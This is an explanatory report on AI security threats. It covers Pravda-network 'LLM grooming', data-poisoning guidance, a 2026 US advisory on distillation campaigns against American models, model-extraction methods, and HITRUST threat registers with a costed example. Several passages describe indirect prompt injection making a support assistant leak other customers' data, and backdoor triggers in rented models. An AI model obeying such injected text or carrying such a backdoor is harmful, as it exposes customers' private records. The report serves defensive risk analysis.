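According to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the best-documented case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material. A report in the AI Incident Database puts its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024.

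In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots, first reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard asked the chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. They repeated false claims in about a third of their answers. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, describes the network's aim as "LLM grooming", publishing so much unreliable material that AI systems absorb it. Days later, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reported that Wikipedia articles and notes on the social network X also cited the network's sites. The Wikipedia links matter because developers train models on Wikipedia.

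Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed the audit's conclusion. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Almost all the Pravda citations were in answers to questions about obscure details that reputable media had not covered.

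Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", topics on which a search finds little except unreliable pages. They also criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions, withholding the full set, and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

The two figures, a third and 5%, are not directly comparable, because the teams used different questions and chatbots. Most of the 416 answers in the later study also added little information, because it had only 13 distinct questions and three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdict each time.

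Alyukov and colleagues' measurements are more convincing than their argument against deliberate seeding. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would have good reason to publish on topics that nobody else covers. They reply that the network translates everything in bulk and shows no sign of targeting such gaps, but they admit that they cannot rule it out. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats both explanations as real, with some falsehoods reaching search results unintentionally and others planted for machines to find. The network may also be trying to influence chatbots without much success.

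Neither audit shows that anyone poisoned a model's training data. When a chatbot cites a web page, it has usually found the page through a search while answering. NewsGuard wrote of "retrieved data" in a passage quoted by Meduza (2025), a Russian news outlet in exile. The Decoder, however, described the same tactic as manipulation of training data. Researchers could distinguish retrieval from training data poisoning by asking the same questions with web search switched off.

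The distinction affects what a supplier should do, because it can block a website from its chatbot's search results within minutes but may have to retrain a model that learned a false claim in training. The mail-order company should record unreliable search results as a separate threat, and can mark it as not applicable as long as its assistant does not search the web.

### What the security agencies advise

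On 22 May 2025 the US National Security Agency (2025) and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain released joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It lists ten general practices, most of which would suit any valuable data, such as encryption, access controls and secure deletion. Three are directly relevant to poisoning. Under these, organisations should take data from reliable sources and record where each item came from. They should store a cryptographic hash of every file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the new version digitally.

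The agencies drew heavily on Carlini and colleagues for their advice about web data. Anyone who downloads a dataset should check the hashes and discard files that have changed, which protects against attackers who buy expired domains and replace the files there. Sites such as Wikipedia should snapshot their pages in random order or hold back recent edits until they are reviewed. Developers who collect their own web data could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. Buyers of a finished model should ask the supplier to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material.

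These measures have gaps. A hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but the file may already have been poisoned by then. Agreement among many websites means little when one network runs them all, as with Pravda. And a supplier can honestly certify that it knows of no poison in its data but have missed some.

Later research has weakened the case for one recommendation. The agencies advise developers to add more clean data so that it will "outnumber" the poisoned examples and the model will forget them, provided that there are few poisoned examples. Less than five months later, Souly and colleagues published their finding that 250 poisoned documents work regardless of the amount of clean text. Clarke and colleagues' evidence that similar clean data can strengthen a backdoor came 18 months after the guidance. Extra data does weaken some kinds of poison, but a provider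 should no longer count it as a control without testing the result.

The agencies also suggest monitoring a model's accuracy, since a sudden change may indicate an attack and a gradual one usually means the incoming data has shifted. Monitoring accuracy could reveal crude poisoning of the mail-order company's spam classifier. The company can keep a fixed set of genuine emails and check how many of them the classifier rejects after each retraining. A backdoor would pass this check because the classifier behaves normally until the trigger appears.

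The May guidance describes no case of poisoning. Yet five months later, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) stated that joint reporting on AI data security had "confirmed" that adversaries were already poisoning training data. The directorate presumably meant the May guidance, which it had helped write. It also cited research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. That figure may be unreliable, because a victim can easily miss a backdoor or mistake bad data for an attack. An officer who copied either statement into a register as proof of frequent attacks would overstate the evidence.

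Since no developer can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them. The limit that the mail-order company set against prompt injection also helps against data poisoning. If its supplier's model contained a backdoor and an email triggered it, the assistant could still open only the sender's own records.

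## Model theft: the 2026 US advisory on distillation

Confirmed cases of data poisoning are rare, but AI companies have reported millions of queries that they regard as attempts to copy their models. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a warning about these attempts. They accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American models without permission.

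Customers of the American suppliers may also notice the effects, because the agencies want suppliers to watch heavy users more closely and give some of them altered answers.

### Three kinds of model theft

"Model theft" can mean taking a model's weights, working out some of its parameters from its answers, or training a rival model on those answers.

Weights are the parameters a model learns in training, and anyone who has the full set can run the model. To get them, a thief must break into the developer's systems or have help from inside. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) cites a related case from 2024, in which the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Access controls and encryption protect weights as they do any valuable file.

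An outsider can sometimes calculate parameters from a model's answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this with simple models on commercial services, including Amazon's. One type, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p. An attacker who sees p can undo the conversion:

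ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

The attacker chooses the inputs x, so each query gives one linear equation for the weights w and the constant b. A model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns, so 101 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

Large language models have far too many parameters for an attacker to calculate them all from the models' outputs. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. That layer converts an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the internal list is much shorter than the list of scores, the scores follow a regular pattern. With enough scores, the team could calculate the layer, apart from an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but not the deeper layers. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after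 the team warned them.

Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, without recovering the stronger model's parameters. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains that developers originally trained the weaker model on the stronger one's probabilities for every possible output. They now also use the stronger model as a judge. The weaker model writes several answers, the stronger one scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

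*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised distillation. How well a rival's model copies the original depends partly on how many of the original's answers the rival obtains and how much computing power it has for training. Distillation transfers selected skills, whereas stolen weights would give the rival the whole model at once.

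### From company reports to an official warning

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported distillation attacks in February 2026, according to Lawfare. One campaign used over 100,000 prompts to try to copy Google Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google's systems countered the campaign automatically.

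Google published its findings in the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series by its Threat Intelligence Group on how attackers use and target AI. The February edition has distillation in its title. The group has since published editions in May, September and November, with titles about software vulnerabilities and autonomous agents. A supplier can therefore expect new material from Google every two to four months.

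The most detailed company report is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges between three Chinese laboratories and its model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

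The prompts also looked harmless individually. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, suggest that somebody is collecting training data. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces examples of step-by-step reasoning.

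Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Such a quick shift is hard to explain as ordinary use by a reseller's customers, although some programmers also switch to a new model on its first day.

To identify the laboratories, Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same activity. This is stronger evidence than suspicious volume alone, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It also did not explain how it separated the laboratories' exchanges from those of the resellers' other customers, so the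 totals may be too high. They may also be too low, since Anthropic could count only the campaigns it detected.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. In the same post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. These interests are a reason to look for confirmation of its claims, which a government with its own sources could in principle provide. In April, a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of large-scale distillation. The joint advisory followed five months later.

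### What the agencies allege

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that six companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges, starting no later than the end of 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

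| Company | Alleged period | Main US models named | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | training V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | since mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude models, GPT-5 | programming, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | improving M2 |
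| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | improving Step 4 |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | step-by-step reasoning |

The entry on Z.AI follows the summary by Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

The agencies say the companies reached the American models by several routes. Some requests went straight to a developer's own interface, and others went through cloud providers or through aggregators, which sell access to many models and obscure who is sending the requests. The companies also used "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that bypass the American suppliers' regional restrictions. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. If a supplier blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

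The agencies matched most of this behaviour to techniques in MITRE ATLAS. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists four methods that the catalogue lacked: pooling accounts to avoid regional and subscription limits, managing all requests from one central system, automatically removing identifying data, and choosing routes by price. These methods resemble purchasing more than hacking, which may be why a catalogue of attacks on AI had not included them. The advisory could lead to new entries in ATLAS, but a supplier can add the methods to its own register straight away.

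### How detection affects honest customers

The agencies' first recommendation is to detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. One warning sign is the subscription-to-usage ratio, which compares an account's subscription with its usage. If an individual subscription runs close to its limit day and night, a whole team may be using it. Other signs are a new account that reaches maximum usage immediately and an account with the throughput of a large business. According to SecureWorld, the agencies also mention shared payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on one topic.

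Honest customers can show many of these signs. The mail-order company's assistant handles thousands of emails, mostly about late parcels, and sends its supplier the same standing instructions with each one. Its usage jumps from almost nothing to the daily maximum when it launches. A researcher running a benchmark may also send thousands of similar questions to several models in turn.

Even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than fraudulent ones. Suppose a supplier has ten million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, the number Anthropic found, and its detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and almost 50,000 honest ones, so about 70% of the flagged accounts would be honest. Combining several signs would make the detector more accurate, and a supplier can have a person review flagged accounts before acting.

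Examining the prompts would help the supplier clear the mail-order company, since replies about parcels are of little use for training a leading model. But those messages may include customers' names, addresses and complaints. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters most often exploited those routes. Genuine students and small companies now have to prove more about themselves before they can use the service.

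### Secretly altered answers

The second recommendation is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts to make them less useful for training. SecureWorld's examples are less thorough reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and changes of style. The supplier would not tell the customer, because a distiller who knew could switch to another account, but the agencies want suppliers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes.

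The effect on an honest customer would depend on the alteration. A change of style or a different correct explanation may do no harm, but less thorough reasoning could make the assistant misread a complicated complaint. The mail-order company would then be paying full price for a worse model. Its earlier security tests might also no longer apply.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. A customer will complain if the supplier wrongly blocks their account, but may blame their own prompts if the answers get slightly worse. Distillers may be better at noticing the change, since the agencies report that the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. A small business without similar tests could go on using degraded answers long after a distiller has switched accounts.

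The number of honest customers affected depends on how certain a supplier must be before it acts. The advisory's executive summary refers to "suspected" attempts, but Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the measure is for "high-confidence" malicious requests. In the hypothetical example above, a supplier that acted on suspicion alone would degrade the service of almost 50,000 honest customers. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. If these safeguards work, a supplier could apply them to everyone without having to guess who is honest.

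The mail-order company can protect itself by running a fixed set of test emails through the assistant every week. If the quality falls while the model version stays the same, it can ask the supplier why. It could also ask for a contract term requiring notice of any deliberate reduction in quality.

### Sharing suspicions between suppliers

Third, the agencies want model suppliers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see. A campaign that spreads its requests across five services may look unremarkable on each. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. But SecureWorld points out that competing laboratories have no established way to share information on the scale the agencies want, and competition law may limit what they can tell each other.

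One supplier's mistake could harm an honest customer's dealings with other suppliers. If a supplier wrongly reports the mail-order company, rival services might refuse or degrade its account just when it needs an alternative. Suppliers can limit this risk by sharing evidence about the resellers' networks instead of lists of suspect customers, and by putting an expiry date on each report. Customers would also need someone to appeal to, and it is unclear who that would be in a joint scheme.

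### The problem with the dates

The agencies publish more conclusions than data. Their sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills, but not how many exchanges or accounts each company used. Some of the evidence also seems to come from the suppliers. SecureWorld reports that the advisory cites industry disclosures about networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that it includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic had published both details in February, so the advisory may not be independent evidence for them.

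The list for DeepSeek has a more serious problem. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but most of those models came out after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| Date | American models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek's releases |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | – |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | – |
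| December 2024 | – | V3 |
| January 2025 | – | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | – |
| March 2025 | – | updated V3 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | – |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | updated R1 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | – |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
| December 2025 | – | V3.2 |

Eight of the twelve models came out after the original R1, so they cannot have contributed to it or to the original V3. Two of the other four names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match any OpenAI product. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or to the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

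The agencies may have meant the whole V3 and R1 families, including later updates. Claude 3.7 could have helped with the updated R1, for example, and GPT-5 with V3.2. The same reading would also explain why the entry on MiniMax lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models allegedly used to improve M2, which came out in October 2025, a few weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. But it would not explain the stated period, because Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, and nobody outside their developers could have queried the public versions by then.

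The family reading also weakens the agencies' argument about cost. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, notes that this figure had persuaded markets that a leading model could be cheap. The figure is for the original V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and says in its report that it excludes earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that V3 cost more than $5.6 million to develop, but the missing amount cannot include data from models released in 2025. It could include data from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, though the agencies do not estimate how much of that data DeepSeek used or what it was worth.

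GPT-oss-20b, on Moonshot's list, is doubtful for a different reason. OpenAI released the model's weights in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and use them, so Moonshot could run the model on its own machines and train on its answers without a fraudulent account. Its inclusion suggests that the agencies listed every American model they believed Moonshot had used, whether or not the use was improper.

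None of this disproves that the campaigns happened. Anthropic's account does not depend on the agencies' list, and intelligence services often withhold evidence to protect their sources. A supplier can record with some confidence that Chinese laboratories queried American models on a large scale through disguised accounts, but it should not treat the model-by-model lists as reliable. The advisory gives much weaker support for the claim that DeepSeek built the original V3 and R1 on the outputs of American models. DeepSeek has denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models to train R1, but accepts that its web data probably included some AI-generated text.

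SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns, and say only that it was likely aware of them.

### How much distillation explains

US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments. This account of their position comes from a US official, and China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters.

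Developers everywhere distil their own large models into cheaper ones. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in a recent trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that American developers also build products on Chinese open models. Using a model that its owner has released is different from disguising an account, however. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objects to the term "distillation attacks" because it may discredit a technique that universities and small companies need, but it supports stopping Chinese laboratories that hack or trick American interfaces.

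The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said distillation was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which provide evidence that outsiders can check. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages. Chinese government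 documents encourage distillation for use in manufacturing but do not tell companies to distil American models.

These records show that distillation is common and that some Chinese researchers do it openly, but not how much worse the Chinese models would be without it. The Jiao Tong team started with an already capable model and warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

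Sokhansanj cites Anthropic's counts as evidence against distillation having a large effect. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, yet its models are among China's best. The argument has some merit, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer benefits. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were 30 times the number of answers in the Jiao Tong project. They would also equal almost a fifth of the roughly 800,000 examples on which DeepSeek reports fine-tuning R1, although nothing shows that they were used for that model. Anthropic also counted only the exchanges it detected on its own service.

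A developer could measure the effect of distillation by training the same model with and without the American outputs, but only the accused companies have the data to do this for their own models. Better detection may provide indirect evidence. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has argued that companies that depend on distillation will struggle as suppliers learn to stop it. If Chinese models keep pace after suppliers appear to have cut off most of the disguised accounts, distillation was probably not the main reason for their progress, unless the suppliers missed many accounts.

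### Breach of terms, crime and security threat

Distillation can breach a contract without breaking the law, and it can do either without threatening anyone's security. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, with exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission. The mail-order company could come up against such terms without meaning to. If it had its language model label 50,000 old emails as spam or genuine and trained its classifier on the labels, that would be distillation in the technical sense. A spam filter hardly competes with a general language model, but the company should read the terms first.

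The agencies write that the Chinese companies violated terms of use. Some press coverage, including the introduction to Johnson's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* (2026), calls the extraction illegal, but Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. Sokhansanj, writing about US law before the advisory, finds that copyright does not fit because an AI system cannot be an author. Trade secret law is also a poor fit because any customer can see ordinary outputs. A trade secret claim would be stronger if distillers obtained information that the supplier hides, such as a model's full internal reasoning. Sokhansanj saw no evidence of this, although Anthropic had reported that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

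The way a distiller gets access creates more legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court interpreted it narrowly in 2021, so using permitted access for a forbidden purpose generally does not violate it. But a company that returns under a false identity after a supplier has cut it off may be violating the act. Suppliers that want to bring such a case should therefore keep records of each ban and how the user got back in, which matter more for this claim than evidence that the user trained a model on the outputs.

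Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum warn that distillation is a security risk because a distilled model may acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards of the original, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. Anthropic adds that governments could use such models for cyberattacks and surveillance. These outcomes are plausible, but neither the number of exchanges nor a breach of terms is evidence of them. Sokhansanj proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, test whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether freely available models already offer the same help.

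A supplier can make the same distinctions in its threat register. A breach of terms may justify closing an account, while false identities also call for evidence that would hold up in court. The supplier should base its severity rating for the security threat on tests of the copied models, which it can run itself when their developer releases the weights.

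## The HITRUST threat register: from a list to a decision about controls

A company's customers cannot easily tell whether its threat register is any good. HITRUST, a US body that certifies information security, offers an AI security certificate that depends partly on the company's register. HITRUST publishes what the register must contain, when the company must review it and what an outside assessor should check, much as the German authorities do for AI cloud services in their AIC4 catalogue.

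### Who can get the certificate

HITRUST certifies organisations that deploy an AI system, whether or not they built the model. A software vendor that feeds online reviews to OpenAI's GPT-4o and sells the resulting reports would qualify. A job board whose staff upload CVs to a chatbot by hand would not, because it only uses a system that another company runs. The mail-order company would qualify because it has connected its rented language model to its own email and order database.

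HITRUST offers the AI certificate only as an addition to one of its general security assessments, which are e1, i1 and r2, from least to most rigorous. It requires this because it considers an AI system only as secure as the servers and software around it. The certificate lasts one year with an e1 or i1 and two years with an r2.

The number of AI requirements depends on the type of model, whether confidential data went into its training or its prompts, and whether the model itself is secret. A system of hand-written rules has 27 requirements, a predictive model 36 to 40, and a generative model 41 to 44. All 44 would apply to the mail-order company, because its assistant puts customers' records into its prompts. The company could rely at least partly on a supplier's HITRUST assessment for 25 of them. Every company has to identify threats itself, because that requirement is not one of the 25.

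HITRUST compiled its list of 13 threats from 22 sources, including ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and OWASP's lists. It contains prompt injection, data poisoning, model extraction, evasion, model inversion, denial of service, tampering with the model, and compromised datasets, models or code from outside suppliers. The remaining four concern language models: hallucinations (which HITRUST calls confabulation), disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency and harmful code. The list is slightly broader than ATLAS because it includes confabulation, which can happen without an attacker.

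The counts of 13 and 44 date from version 11.4.0 of the CSF, HITRUST's control framework, and most of their sources are from 2024 or earlier. HITRUST (2026) released version 11.8.0 on 8 May 2026 with a mapping to OWASP's 2025 ranking, which OWASP replaced three months later. In late October, *HITRUST adds AI security tools & third-party risk updates* (Catugal, 2026) reported that version 11.9 had broader AI coverage. The changes HITRUST had put out for comment earlier in the year were for its general assessments and dealt with attackers who use AI to find software flaws faster. HITRUST warns that the number of AI requirements may change, so a company should take its count from the version its assessor will use.

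### What a provider must do, and when

Two HITRUST requirements oblige a provider to act on the list of threats. In the one on identifying threats, HITRUST expects the provider to work out which AI-specific threats apply to its system before it deploys a new model, at least every six months after that, and whenever the system has a security incident. The provider must record each threat in a register, with a description and the parts of the system it affects, such as training data, models or interfaces.

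Under the threat modelling requirement, the provider must evaluate its exposure to each threat in the register, list the countermeasures it already has, and decide whether it needs more, given how much risk it is willing to take. The same deadlines apply, but the provider must also repeat this process whenever it identifies a new threat.

The provider has to model a new threat only after noticing it, and has to look for new threats only twice a year, so an attack that researchers publish the day after a review could go unnoticed for almost six months. Neither requirement mentions new tools or data sources. When the mail-order company let its assistant search old emails, it created a new route for attackers without deploying a new model. A careful officer would therefore read each ATLAS release and review the register whenever the assistant gains access to a new tool or data source.

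A third requirement is to test whether the countermeasures work. The provider must run security tests, such as red teaming, at least once a year and before it deploys new models or significantly changed infrastructure. It must then act on the results.

### What the assessor samples

An external assessor first looks for a policy and a procedure covering each part of a requirement, then for evidence that the company follows them. The assessor can also score whether the company measures its own performance and manages the problems it finds, but the e1 and i1 assessments leave both out, according to HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026).

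HITRUST suggests that the assessor pick a sample of entries from the register, check that each has a detailed description and the affected components, and confirm that the company reviewed the register on time. This works well for finding sloppy entries but poorly for finding missing ones, because a sample of the register cannot include a threat the company overlooked. To find missing entries, an assessor could pick a few recent techniques from ATLAS and ask where the register covers them.

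The suggested test for threat modelling is stronger in this respect. The assessor samples recent incidents and newly identified threats, and asks for evidence that the company modelled each one. If the mail-order company had an incident in May and its last threat model dates from February, the assessor will see that the company didn't update the model after the incident.

HITRUST then reviews a sample of the assessor's work and awards the certificate if the AI requirements average at least 83 out of 100 with an e1 or i1 assessment, or 62 with an r2. Because only the average has to meet the threshold, a company with 44 requirements could score zero on seven and still average 84 if it scored 100 on the rest. In principle, those seven could include the register, the threat modelling and the tests. However, HITRUST can demand a corrective action plan for such weaknesses. It checks progress on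 these plans a year into an r2 certificate, and revokes the AI certificate if that check goes badly enough.

### A register for the support assistant

A short register for the mail-order company might look like this:

| Threat | Affected components | Best evidence | Controls in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant reveal other customers' data (indirect prompt injection) | Language model, incoming mail, email archive, replies | Demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 | Access only to the sender's order records; no external images or links |
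| Spam teaches the classifier to reject genuine mail (data poisoning) | Classifier, training emails | Demonstrated in 2008 with inside knowledge | Fixed set of test emails after each retraining |
| A phrase in an email triggers a backdoor in the rented model (compromised third-party model) | Language model | Laboratory experiments | Same limits as for prompt injection |
| A flood of long emails slows the assistant and runs up its bill (denial of service) | Incoming mail, language model | None collected yet | Limit on messages per sender |
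| The assistant promises a refund the company does not offer (confabulation) | Language model, replies | The company's own tests | None yet |
| Somebody copies the model through its answers (model extraction) | Language model | Large campaigns reported in 2026 | None: the supplier bears most of the loss |

HITRUST requires only the first two columns. The company needs the last column for its threat modelling anyway, and the officer uses the evidence column to see which entries a new report might change. The company keeps the entry on model extraction even though it does nothing about that threat, because otherwise an assessor could not tell whether the company had considered and dismissed the threat or had never heard of it.

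### From a listed threat to a standard control

The register does not show which controls the company could add. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* framework (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) helps with this step by matching the techniques in ATLAS to controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue.

HITRUST divides a system into four elements: the environment (networks, computers and storage), the AI platform (the operating system and applications), the model, and the data used to train or tune it. An organisation must address each risk in at least one element. The same control can mean something different in each element. For the mail-order company, restricting access to the environment means deciding which programs can read the email archive, while restricting access to the data means deciding who can change the emails that train the classifier.

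Kressel and colleagues discuss residual risk, the risk that remains once controls are in place, which the organisation has to accept, transfer or manage some other way. They also recommend treating a model as sensitive if it changes after processing sensitive information, since an attacker may be able to extract the information from it. The mail-order company retrains its classifier on customers' emails, so it should protect the classifier as carefully as the emails.

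SAFE-AI dates from April 2025, five months before MITRE added its first large group of agent techniques to ATLAS. It therefore does not cover the technique the mail-order company fears, stealing data through an agent's tools. A quarterly analysis by HITRUST (2026) covers it, pairing it with eight ATLAS mitigations and three of HITRUST's own AI requirements. One of those requirements is that a person can check the model's output before the system acts on it.

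### Pricing one entry

The mail-order company's limit on database access protects its order records but not its archive of old emails, which contain other customers' addresses and complaints. An attacker could write an email that makes the assistant quote from those old emails in its reply. The company is considering paying employees to check every reply that draws on the archive. All the figures in this example are invented.

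The expected yearly loss from a threat is the number of incidents per year multiplied by the loss per incident. The officer estimates 0.2 incidents a year, or one every five years, at $500,000 each, for an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The checks would cost $120,000 a year and prevent only 70% of incidents, because tired employees would miss some. This would save $70,000 a year, which is less than the checks cost, so the company accepts the risk for now.

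Then the officer learns that criminals have started using this method against other retailers, and raises the estimate to 0.6 incidents a year.

| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected yearly loss | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Yearly saving from the checks | $70,000 | $210,000 |
| Yearly cost of the checks | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Net result | –$50,000 | +$90,000 |

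The decision reverses, although neither the assistant nor the control has changed. The checks pay for themselves once the frequency exceeds

$120,000 / (0.7 × $500,000) ≈ 0.34 incidents a year,

or about one every three years. A report that raised the estimate from 0.2 to 0.3 would be worth recording but would not justify the checks.

The result also depends on what else the company could buy. Suppose it could remove personal details from the archive for $30,000 a year and so prevent half the incidents. That would save $50,000 a year even at the original frequency, so the company should have done it before the report arrived. At the higher frequency, it would leave 0.3 incidents a year. The checks would then save only $105,000 a year, less than the $120,000 they cost, so the new intelligence would no longer justify them. This is a good reason for HITRUST's rule that companies list their existing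 countermeasures before they consider new ones.

The calculation counts only the company's own losses. Customers also suffer when a fraudster obtains their addresses, and the company may never have to compensate them. A control that fails this test may still be right or legally required.

### Why nobody knows the frequency

The frequency is the least reliable number in the calculation, and the company's own experience will not improve it quickly. If incidents happen independently at a steady rate, a company that faces 0.2 a year has an 82% chance of a year without one. At 0.6 a year, the chance is still 55%, so a year without incidents does very little to show which estimate is right. The company would need nearly nine years without an incident to be 95% confident that the true rate was below the break-even point of 0.34, and by then both the assistant and the attacks would have changed a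 great deal.

Nine similar companies could gather the same amount of evidence in one year if they shared it, but public records are a poor substitute for sharing. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found that 36 US states require organisations to report data breaches to the attorney general or another agency, but only 21 publish the reports. Even a complete list of breaches would, like the ATLAS case studies, leave out the companies that ran a similar assistant and had no breach.

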